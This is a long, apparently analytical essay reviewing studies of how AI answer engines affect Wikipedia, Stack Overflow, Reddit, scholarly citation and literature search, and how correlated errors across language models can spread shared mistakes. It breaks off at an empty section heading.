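Wikipedia's editors settle policies and disputes on project pages, which ordinary readers rarely see. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) compared edits to these pages with edits to articles over the site's 25 years. After ChatGPT's release, edits to project pages fell by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to the discussions attached to them fell by 25%. Discussion of individual articles rose by about 11%, though the evidence for that is weak. The drops came at once and did not grow, which is odd if they reflect the slow spread of AI tools. Because they are relative, they could also mean that people edited articles more, not that they edited project pages less. If project-page editing did fall, the decline affects the places where editors agree on how to handle errors and disputed sources.

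### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, the reader and the contributor are often the same person. A programmer with an unusual problem posts a question, someone answers it, and the page helps others who have the same problem later. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the site loses both a visit and a new page, and the answer stays in a private conversation.

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) summarise the early evidence in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found in 2024 that questions on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The fall was largest for the most widely used programming languages, which have the most examples in a model's training data. Burtch, Lee and Chen, also in 2024, found a fall on Stack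 Overflow but no comparable fall on Reddit, and attributed the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties.

The number of questions continued to fall, and by 2026 Stack Overflow was receiving only a small fraction of what it had received before ChatGPT. A model could presumably already answer most of the lost questions, so the loss of pages overstates the loss of knowledge. The questions that matter most for the long tail are those nobody has answered before, such as ones about a new library or a rare fault, and a model can't learn the answers from Stack Overflow if people no longer ask there.

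### Reddit

Reddit is the main counterexample. Zhang and colleagues found that commenting rose there after Google expanded AI Overviews.

Google's content policy bars AI Overviews from referring to communities that Reddit marks as adult, although ordinary search results can include them. The researchers therefore used adult communities as a comparison group. They followed 70,683 ordinary communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, and treated 15 August 2024, when Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries, as the start of the effect. Relative to adult communities, comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0%, from an average of 105 a day, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The researchers found no clear effect on new posts.

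Small communities gained the most in proportion:

| Subscribers in December 2023 | Extra comments per day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 238 or fewer | 0.7 | +49% |
| 239 to 2,080 | 6.1 | +56% |
| 2,081 to 12,385 | 11.1 | +36% |
| More than 12,385 | 35.3 | +10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews lead people to "hidden gems" they would not otherwise have found. If they are right, this is the best evidence so far that AI answers can help obscure parts of the web.

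Their explanation is that a summary can be enough for people looking up a fact, such as the capital of France, but people who want to know what living in Paris is like may still want to read the whole discussion. The researchers had a language model sort the communities into these two kinds, and the gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built on experience and opinion as in those built on facts.

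The gain shrank after Google launched its more conversational AI Mode around the world on 21 August 2025. In experience-based communities, it fell by about three quarters, from about 17 comments a day per community before the launch to under five between the launch and December. In fact-based communities, it fell from eight to about the same level. These totals come from adding up the paper's coefficients.

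I am less sure that AI Overviews caused the gain. Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite Reddit far less often than ordinary results do, and people rarely click on cited links. It is hard to see how AI Overviews could then raise commenting by half in small communities.

A change in Google's ordinary ranking is another possible cause. Google began a broad ranking update on 15 August 2024, the same day as the expansion, and any boost it gave Reddit's ordinary communities would look the same in these data as an effect of the expansion. The researchers found that an earlier ranking update, in March 2024, had no effect on comments, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the August one.

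The comparison group is another weakness. Adult communities mostly share images and get far fewer comments, about 32 a day on average. The study also included only communities that were active in December 2023, and many small forums fade after a busy month. If small adult forums fade faster than small ordinary ones, the ordinary ones will seem to gain. This is less likely because the two groups moved roughly in parallel before August 2024. However, commenting in the ordinary communities began to rise relative to the adult ones after May, which the researchers attribute to the American launch of AI Overviews that month.

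Reddit's discussions grew, and it avoided the kind of collapse that Stack Overflow suffered. It is still unclear whether AI Overviews caused the growth.

### The loop, link by link

The fear behind all these studies is of a feedback loop in which AI answers weaken the sources they depend on. The loop runs only if all six of its steps occur.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. AI answers use text that volunteers wrote | Measured for pages that engines cite, but not for text that a model learned in training |
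| 2. Fewer people visit the site | Measured for busy Wikipedia articles, but not for obscure ones |
| 3. Fewer visitors become contributors | Weak or mixed for Wikipedia, strong for questions on Stack Overflow, and apparently reversed for comments on Reddit |
| 4. Pages become fewer, older or worse | Measured for new questions on Stack Overflow, but Wikipedia's total edits have risen |
| 5. AI answers get worse as a result | Not measured |
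| 6. Readers respond to the worse answers | Not measured |

A rough calculation shows how much a fall in search visits could contribute to Wikipedia's loss of new editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite industry estimates that 70% to 80% of Wikipedia's visits from elsewhere come through search. A 5% fall in search visits would therefore cut total visits from elsewhere by about 4%. If new registrations fell in proportion, they would also drop by about 4%, compared with the 36% they have fallen since 2016. AI Overviews have spread to many more searches since 2024, so the effect is probably larger today, but even an effect three times as large would explain only a third of the fall.

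The fourth link could operate even if the total number of edits did not fall. Henner says that the quality of Wikipedia's content has improved, but warns that experienced editors who leave are becoming harder to replace. The total is a poor guide to the state of a rarely read article that one enthusiast looks after, and if that person stops, nobody may notice for years.

Villa's figures suggest that neglected articles lose readers faster. Among the important English articles, views of the 10% edited most recently fell by about 7%, while views of the 10% left unedited the longest fell by 34%. The gap was 19 percentage points in Italian, 14 in French and only one in Japanese. Search engines and readers may prefer fresh articles, so neglected articles get fewer visits and then even fewer edits. The cause could also run the other way, because people are more likely to edit an article that many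 others are reading. When Villa allowed for topic, length, number of editors and other features, staleness still predicted a decline, but topic and language mattered more.

For the fifth link, Lyu and colleagues cite laboratory work on "model collapse", in which language models get worse when their training data consist largely of other models' output. They worry that a fall in human contributions would leave future models with worse training data. Answer engines would be affected sooner because they need current pages to retrieve. When nobody updates an article, the engine either repeats the old version or turns to a source that someone has a commercial reason to keep current.

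Poorer answers might stop the loop by sending people back to Wikipedia. But readers would first have to notice that an answer was out of date or incomplete, and most never open the page where they could check.

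## Research papers: finding the literature through AI

People who read an AI answer can usually do without its sources, but researchers have to cite the papers they rely on. Reference lists going back more than a century show which papers researchers found and used. Scholars have already used these lists once to debate whether a new way of searching narrows what people find.

### When journals went online

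James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Science* in July 2008 that online journals were narrowing scholarship. He used a database of 34 million articles, their citations from 1945 to 2005, and records of which journal issues were online between 1998 and 2005. As more issues came online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer journals and articles, according to *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors.

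Evans blamed the efficiency of online search. Someone looking for one article in a bound volume used to turn past others they had not asked for, while someone who searches and follows links soon arrives at the prevailing opinion. The Wilson Quarterly's *Virtually Invisible* summarised the warning that scholars would agree sooner and ideas outside the consensus would soon disappear.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found the opposite trend in citations to more than 27 million papers. They counted the citations each paper received within two years of publication and within five, excluding first authors' citations of their own work. The table shows their two-year figures.

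| Field | Papers that received 80% of citations, 1990 | The same, 2005 | Papers cited at least once, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% | 80% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% | 60% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% | 55% |

In the humanities, where scholars mostly cite books, 7.2% of articles received 80% of the citations in 2005, and there was no trend.

Evans had measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so Larivière and colleagues calculated that too. It fell for most of the century, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Another way to write the index is

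HHI = (1 + v²) / n

where n is the number of cited papers and v is the standard deviation of their citation counts divided by the mean. If twice as many papers receive citations and v stays the same, the index halves, although the famous papers tower over the rest as much as before. Larivière and colleagues themselves put the fall down to the growing number of papers.

The percentages in the table allow for that growth, but they include papers that nobody cited. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) confirmed in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* that citations had spread out, and traced this mainly to a fall in the number of uncited papers. They linked that fall to the growing weight of Asia and Europe in research. More papers now get a first citation, but this doesn't necessarily mean that each scholar draws on a wider range.

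Both sides may well be right, because they analysed their data differently. Evans looked at how citations changed as more journal issues went online, while Larivière and colleagues looked at how all citations changed over time. Online access could push each scholar towards the same papers even as the growth of science spreads citations across more papers overall. Larivière and colleagues concede that they did not test online access, but argue that an effect invisible in the total must be marginal or an artefact. AI tools could likewise steer every user to the same famous papers even as the total number of cited papers rises.

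Citations also miss much of what people read, because a scholar can come across something unexpected, learn from it and never cite it. The Wilson Quarterly describes a randomised trial in which free articles drew many more readers than articles behind a subscription, but no more citations. Open Access News (2008) suggested that researchers might be viewing more articles and citing fewer.

### References from a model's memory

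When language models answer from memory, they name well-known papers more readily than obscure ones, as they do with brands, presumably because their training text mentions the well-known ones more often.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. They gave the model each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, without web search, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper itself had. Of the 274,497 references it produced, 116,939 (43%) matched a real paper in their database. About 90% of those real papers were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the top-1% share in the papers' own reference lists.

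Made-up references could explain some of this. If the model makes up a reference whenever it has learned only part of an obscure paper's details, only the famous papers remain after the check against the database. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared the remaining references with an equal number of the most cited references in each original list, and the model's choices still had more citations.

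The model's real references included fewer papers from before 2000 than the human lists did, more from 2000 to 2012, and fewer from later years, so the median year was the same. They fitted the subject of each paper about as well as the original references did, but the model cited the author's own earlier work less often.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models from seven companies for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, again without search. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% of the references matched nothing in three scholarly databases. The references that did match had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, against a baseline of 50 to 100, and 77% to 92% of them were open access (free to read), against a baseline of 50% to 55%.

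The prompts partly explain why the papers the models cited were famous, because Naser asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" papers. The models invented 74.1% of the references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for foundational work. Both rates are well above the overall 42%, probably because this comparison used only some of the prompts.

AI models also invent references more often on neglected subjects. Naser cites one study in which GPT-4o invented 28% to 29% of its references on less visible mental illnesses such as body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 6% on major depression. In another, four models invented more than 80% of their references for questions about lower-income countries. A researcher who asks about a little-studied subject therefore gets fewer real references and has to do more checking.

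Models also choose differently depending on what the citation is for. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from the main 2025 language technology conferences and removed about 64,000 sentences containing citations, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap and asked for a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

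Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, and the models did so 11% to 17% of the time. When the human sentence was critical, the model's version was critical in only 35% to 51% of cases and supportive in up to 31%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed the tone.

The models favoured famous papers most when citing support for a claim, choosing papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. Human authors tend to cite recent, less famous papers when they criticise something, but the models' choices in those cases were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. All the conference papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the newest work could not have been in their training data, but Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern among older papers that could have been in it.

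Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers linked by joint papers. Of the citations they could place in this network, 7% to 10% of those chosen by human authors were to the authors' own work or a direct collaborator's, compared with 1.6% or less for every model. A model can therefore introduce scholars to work from outside their own circle, though it tends to pick well-known researchers.

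### Research assistants that search first

Research assistants built for scholars search a database before they write, and the sources they cite appear much less famous. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) tested Asta, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*. Asta runs two searches for each question. One matches keywords in about 108 million abstracts, and the other looks for passages with a similar meaning in more than 12 million open-access papers. A ranking program keeps the 50 best passages, and a language model picks out quotations and writes a report around them.

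The researchers asked Asta ten broad questions about the study of science, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact. In the first round, its reports cited 262 works. Of these, 56 (21%) had more than 100 citations and 28 (11%) had none.

For comparison, the median reference in the human-written texts of *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a set of test questions for research tools, has 31 citations.

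| Who chose the references | Median citations per reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 31 | *DeepScholar-Bench* |
| Ten models, from memory | 359 to 1,133, depending on the model | Naser |
| Asta, after searching | 4 to 62, depending on the question | Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa |

The rows cover different subjects, and the Asta medians need some caution because the paper prints the same ten medians for both rounds of testing, even though many of the references changed between them. Still, the gap between memory and search is too wide for the difference in subjects to explain.

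Across all its users, Asta had cited about 2.1 million different publications some four million times, an average of roughly twice each, so its citations were spread very widely. The publications are mostly recent, with 55% dating from 2020 or later. The most common source is arXiv, a free archive where authors post their own papers.

Asta's references also changed between runs. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa repeated their questions four days later, between 34% and 95% of the original references came back, depending on the question. On the least stable question, the two reports shared 13 of the 54 works that appeared in either (a Jaccard similarity of 0.24). An obscure paper has a reasonable chance of appearing in one of these reports, but a scholar who runs the tool once may miss it.

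General-purpose tools did less well. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) reports a small test of academic surveys written by Google's and OpenAI's deep-research tools, which run many searches over several minutes before writing a long report. Both were below average at picking out the more valuable papers, and both had a region-specific gap, which was larger for Google's. They mostly drew on survey papers and summaries instead of the original research, so the existing surveys got the credit for that research.

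These comparisons all treat human reference lists as the standard, which may overrate them. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that reads a whole paper, writes its own keyword searches, follows the references of what it finds and ranks the results. It recovered about ten times as many of the relevant papers as simple keyword search did. A language model rated only 51% of the human authors' citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automated rankings. Authors also cite software and foundational work that isn't strictly on the topic, so a low rating doesn't necessarily make a reference padding. Still, the result suggests that a tool isn't necessarily wrong when its list differs from the human one.

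The restriction to open-access text is a more serious problem because it affects some fields far more than others. According to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), more than 80% of papers are open access in astronomy and tropical medicine, about half in biomedicine, and fewer than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. The paper also reports a comparison by Lau and Golder (2025) in which an AI literature tool found 39.5% of the studies relevant to a set of reviews, while conventional searching found 94.5%.

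Language models invent many references when asked about poorer countries, but *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises research in which the usual bias towards certain countries was weaker in models' recommendations than in real citations. Both findings can be true because the first is about the country in the question and the second is about who wrote the recommended papers. Few researchers have measured whether the tools overlook papers in languages other than English.

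### AI as a research method

Evans also co-wrote a much-quoted January 2026 study in *Nature*, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which people sometimes cite as proof that AI search narrows science. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to search 41.3 million papers for those whose authors had used AI in their research. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.85 times as many citations as those who don't, according to UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI adoption shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63% and reduced engagement between scientists by 22%.

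The study measures the use of AI as a research method, such as predicting a protein's shape with a neural network. It doesn't measure how scientists found the papers they read. One plausible reason for the narrowing is that such methods need a lot of data, which draws scientists to subjects where data already exist. This could happen even if everyone searched the literature by hand. The figures of 3.02 and 4.85 also compare different people, and productive scientists may have been quicker to take up AI.

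### Lost solutions to Erdős's problems

The best-known case of AI finding forgotten papers comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems in scattered papers and talks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023. He had always found it hard to tell which had been solved and which had been forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine. The site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, when the research group Epoch AI described it in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. In practice, "open" on the site meant that a mathematician had searched for a solution and not found one.

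As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent time on a problem from the list of Erdős problems before finding that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", could describe hundreds of papers. In October 2025, Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers where every large enough number is a sum of at most r members. It asks whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it in a 100-page 1980 paper that about 700 later works cite, any of which might have held the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first try.

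According to Scientific American, Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from a university post to work at OpenAI. They had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem that the site listed as open. It found published solutions to ten, including problem 339, and partial results on about ten more.

On 12 October, OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck announced the first find as an achievement in literature search. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. AI has since helped produce new solutions to Erdős problems, but the solutions to these ten already existed.

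The papers were hard to find for different reasons:

- **Problem 515** asks about integrals along a path for a certain class of functions. A 1984 paper proved a more general theorem in different vocabulary and never mentioned Erdős or the problem.
- **Problem 1043** is about the shadows that certain shapes cast on a line. Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, which even the standard review of the paper had overlooked. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.
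- **Problem 750** needed one more step. A 1982 paper proved something slightly different, and GPT-5 pointed out that the answer follows easily from it.

Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though the model was sometimes too enthusiastic about partial results.

Their search doesn't show how many solutions GPT-5 missed. By the time of the Scientific American article, AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, most of them by literature search. Some of those problems may have joined the list after the first sweep, but that sweep probably missed a good number of old solutions. Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others now post failed AI searches on the site as evidence that a problem is open, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

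### Exact questions and broad ones

Mathematicians have traditionally looked for a lost theorem by following references or guessing the phrase its author used. Both methods fail for a forgotten paper, because few later papers cite it and it may use other words. An AI model can search using the problem statement instead. It can also match the problem to a theorem stated in different vocabulary, as with problem 515, and then read the paper to check.

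Popularity has little influence on such a search, because hardly any other paper comes close to answering the question. Suppose a search engine ranks papers by similarity of meaning, with a small bonus for citations:

score = similarity + 0.05 × log₁₀(citations)

The numbers below are invented.

| | Similarity | Citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question, forgotten paper | 0.90 | 5 | 0.93 |
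| Exact question, famous paper | 0.60 | 5,000 | 0.78 |
| Broad question, forgotten paper | 0.70 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Broad question, famous paper | 0.70 | 5,000 | 0.88 |

The forgotten paper ranks first on the exact question despite the bonus. On a broad question, such as "what are the important results on additive bases?", hundreds of papers fit about equally well, so the bonus determines which ones rank highest. A model's memory has much the same effect, because the model is more likely to search for and recognise names it learned in training.

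The answer to an exact question is also easier to check, because a theorem either settles problem 339 or it doesn't. If any relevant paper will do, an answer engine can always replace one paper with a better-known one.

Some audits fit this account and others complicate it. GPT-4o named famous papers when Algaba and colleagues asked for relevant references, and so did the ten models Naser tested. But none of those models could search, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a broad question from that of relying on memory.

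Asta's ten questions were broad, yet its references included many little-cited works. Similarly, *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports that systems which write survey articles by retrieving the most similar papers bring in more recent and little-cited ones than systems that also weigh citations. Retrieving by similarity alone corresponds to removing the bonus from the formula. The papers that fit a broad question then rank nearly at random, and since most papers have few citations, so do most of the results. A broad question therefore brings back famous papers only if something in the system rewards fame, whether the ranking, the model's memory or a prompt that asks for "influential" work. A weakness of the similarity-based systems was that they favoured recent papers, while human authors sometimes went back as far as 30 years.

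A broad request can also turn up unexpected papers from other fields. The mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his colleagues had proved a theorem about covering geometric shapes, and he asked GPT-5 for similar results in other areas, including the most important papers. It named a 2000 paper on optimisation with several goals at once. The paper is famous among computer scientists, but Zhivotovskiy's group had not seen its connection to their work, which led them to extend their theorem.

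### The Spanish plume

Meteorologists gave five AI tools a harder test of exact questions in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026). For an earlier review, David Schultz and colleagues had searched four databases for the exact phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe, and collected 102 articles published between 1968 and 2023. In July and August 2026, the researchers gave the AI tools the same task without showing them the list.

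The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42 of the 102 articles on the list. ChatGPT's deep research found 40, Gemini's 16, Anthropic's Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. Together, the five tools found 57. Gemini reported 19 more articles without naming them, and some of those may also have been on the list. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

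A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which indexes titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts. The phrase is exact, but 84 of the articles mention it only in passing, and a search limited to titles and abstracts can't find those. Even among the 18 articles in which the plume matters to the argument, the tools found only between 4 and 12.

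Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code the same prompt twice, once on the open web and once signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

| | Codex, open web | Codex, signed in | Claude Code, open web | Claude Code, signed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles found, of 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Share found, before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Share found, 2020 onwards | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

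There was only one run of each kind, and Asta's results show how much two runs can differ, but a rise from 15 to 79 is far too large to be chance. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, where Codex's count rose from 21 of 62 articles to 53.

A subscription doesn't remove every barrier. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles on the list before it signed in, while Codex, which wasn't blocked, found 8. Wiley offers many articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a search can't match phrases in them. *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles, and the tools together found 2 of its 11 from before 2005, compared with 7 of the 11 from that period in other journals.

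GPT-5 found the Erdős solutions in papers it could open, and other lost solutions may be in journals it could not. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to search with the tool through their library's subscriptions, note where websites block it, and check separately for missing publishers and older articles. People without a university login can follow only part of that advice.

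## Shared errors: when many people read the same wrong answer

If one researcher misses an important paper, another who searched differently may find it and point it out. This works only because their mistakes differ. When everyone has read the same wrong answer, they agree with each other and may not notice the error.

Researchers call mistakes correlated errors when different models, or copies of one answer, make them on the same questions. Such errors weaken epistemic resilience, a society's ability to notice and correct widely shared errors.

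People who share a source tend to be wrong together, though no more often on average. Suppose a million people look up one fact, and every source is wrong 10% of the time. If they all use different sources, about 100,000 of them end up wrong, and they keep meeting people who know better. If they all use the same source, there is a 90% chance that nobody is wrong and a 10% chance that everybody is. The average is still 100,000, but when the shared source is wrong, nobody is left to object. A shared source also makes correction easier, because a single correction reaches everybody once somebody notices the mistake.

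### Five sources, or one source five times

Suppose someone checks a yes-or-no question with five sources, each wrong 10% of the time, and goes with the majority. If the sources err independently, the chance that three, four or five of them are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. Now suppose that in 60% of cases all five copy the same original, and in the other 40% they work independently as before. The chance of a wrong majority is then

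0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.063

or 6.3%. That is seven times as high, and not much better than the 10% for a single source.

Copying also usually removes the disagreement that would warn readers of an error. With independent sources, all five are wrong together on only one question in 100,000, so almost every wrong majority has at least one source that disagrees. With copying, all five are wrong together on 6% of questions, and about 95% of wrong majorities are unanimous.

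A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent sources that a group of similar ones is worth:

effective number of independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for exact copies. (The effective number used earlier for citations is a different measure, of how evenly an engine spreads them.) The formula is derived from the noise that remains after averaging n estimates whose errors are correlated. In the copying example r is 0.6, so the five sources count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent sources.

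Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps. Ten of them count as 1.6 independent sources, and the total can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Halving the correlation to 0.3 would raise the value of the original five to 2.3.

### Models that make the same mistakes

People who distrust one chatbot can ask another, but this helps only if the two fail on different questions or in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail in different ways, using two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

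| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| The same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random picking would predict | 97.5% | 100% |

This 60% is unrelated to the 60% in the copying example. It measures how often two models fail in the same way when both fail on a question, not how often both fail, so it can't be used as r in the formula.

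Models from the same company agreed more often on their wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture and models that were more accurate. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about five percentage points more often, while sharing a developer added about two points. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

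If accurate models fail alike, then as companies improve their models, a second opinion from a rival will catch fewer of the remaining mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), in which Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found in 2025 that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

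Some of the agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and the leaderboard will count it as a shared mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors. The leaderboard models answered from memory, whereas answer engines read pages first. This could make the engines' errors more varied if they read different pages, or less varied if the pages repeat each other.

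Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded other models' answers, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. An AI fact-checker could miss errors in AI answers in the same way.

Their other test was a simulated job market in which every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were no doubt unsuitable, and competent human recruiters would have rejected them too. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying elsewhere won't help.

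### A winner before the fight

The mistaken AI Overview about the Jake Paul fight answered "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", a search that was trending on Google on 19 December 2025. Grossman and colleagues ran the search that day, before the fight. Of the several pages the answer drew on, only the satirical Facebook post named Paul as the winner. Joshua won that night by a knockout in the sixth round.

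The question was worded as if the fight were over. Honest pages could only preview it, so presumably none of them named a winner, and the joke was the only page that answered the question. A majority vote among the sources would not have helped, because one page named Paul, none named Joshua, and pages that don't address a claim don't count against it.

The citations made this worse. A reader who saw several links under the answer could reasonably think that several sources supported it, but only one supported the claim that mattered. A list of search results would probably have shown the joke beside previews giving the time of the fight, making the mistake obvious. Software could also have caught it by comparing the date of the fight with the current time.

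This error could not last long, because every sports site had the real result within hours. Google rarely shows AI Overviews for fresh news, and one case among 863 trending topics is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. A false answer about a minor historical question would be more troublesome, because no event would soon reveal the mistake.

### Pages that another AI wrote

A person wrote the Facebook post as a joke. Answer engines also cite pages written by language models, so a model's mistakes can return in AI answers with a link attached.

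Allaham and Diakopoulos tried to measure how common this is in their audit of four engines, which had cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of the pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 3,056 of these pages, or 16%, as AI-written or likely to be. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

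The true share of cited pages written by AI is probably higher than the 16% that Pangram detected. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts that the researchers had models write. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, assuming that AI wrote all of them. If it misses the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share is about 23% (0.16/0.69).

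Readers have little chance of spotting these pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged ones, and none disclosed that the author had used AI. Of the websites they could read, 28% had at least one flagged page, and two thirds of those had exactly one, so blocking a few bad sites would remove only a small part of the flagged pages. Some of these pages were on sites that people have good reason to trust, including the US government's archive of biomedical papers.

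An AI-written page, even an accurate one, may not be independent of the answer that cites it. Suppose a model makes a mistake about a drug, and five small health sites use that model to write articles that repeat it. An answer engine that searches for the drug finds five separately owned websites that agree. Each looks like an independent source, but all five repeat one model's answer, which is the 60% case in the arithmetic above.

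*RAG Collapse* (2026) finds in simulations that when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself, its answers collapse towards the same content. It also points out that AI detectors would miss a large part of this problem. A journalist writing about the best films of all time might ask ChatGPT for a list and then write the whole article themselves. A detector would correctly classify the text as human, but the model would still have chosen the films. People have always copied from the same sources or from Google's top results, but AI makes it much cheaper to produce large numbers of such articles.

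An AI answer engine can repeat an error by drawing on an article that corrects it. In 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched in the United States, they advised people to put glue on pizza, and journalists reported the mistake widely. Fortune (2024) described a report by The Verge that someone who asked Google how much glue to add to a pizza could still get the bad advice, now with a Business Insider article about the mistake as its source. In an ordinary list of results, that article would have warned the reader, but the AI Overview repeated the advice without the warning. When Fortune's own reporters tried similar searches, no AI Overview appeared, and they suspected that Google had stepped in.

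### Errors that change from reader to reader

Errors are less widely shared than the arithmetic suggests because different engines mostly cite different pages for the same question, and a single engine often gives a different answer when asked again. Different pages seem to lead to different text. Grossman and colleagues made small edits to the wording of searches and found that the wording of the answer changed more when the sources changed more (a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini). However, they compared words rather than facts, and two differently worded answers can make the same mistake.

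When errors vary from run to run, fewer people see each one, but each one is harder to catch. Suppose an engine answers a question wrongly in 10% of runs, independently each time. A reader who gets the wrong answer and asks again has a 90% chance of seeing the right one, so asking twice is a quick and effective check, but most people have no reason to do it. A journalist who hears about the mistake and tries the search five times has only a 41% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). The company's own testers have the same problem, and a reader who complains may have only a screenshot as evidence.

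An error that everybody sees at least becomes news, as the glue error did, but one that reaches a tenth of those who ask a rarely discussed question might mislead readers for a long time.

Variation between engines and runs helps only with mistakes that come from chance. If the web has just one page on a subject and that page is wrong, or if the model learned something false in training, asking again will usually bring the same wrong answer. Nobody can tell from a single answer which kind of mistake it contains. Comparing several answers can therefore protect readers from some errors, but the variation also makes errors harder to track down.

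### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

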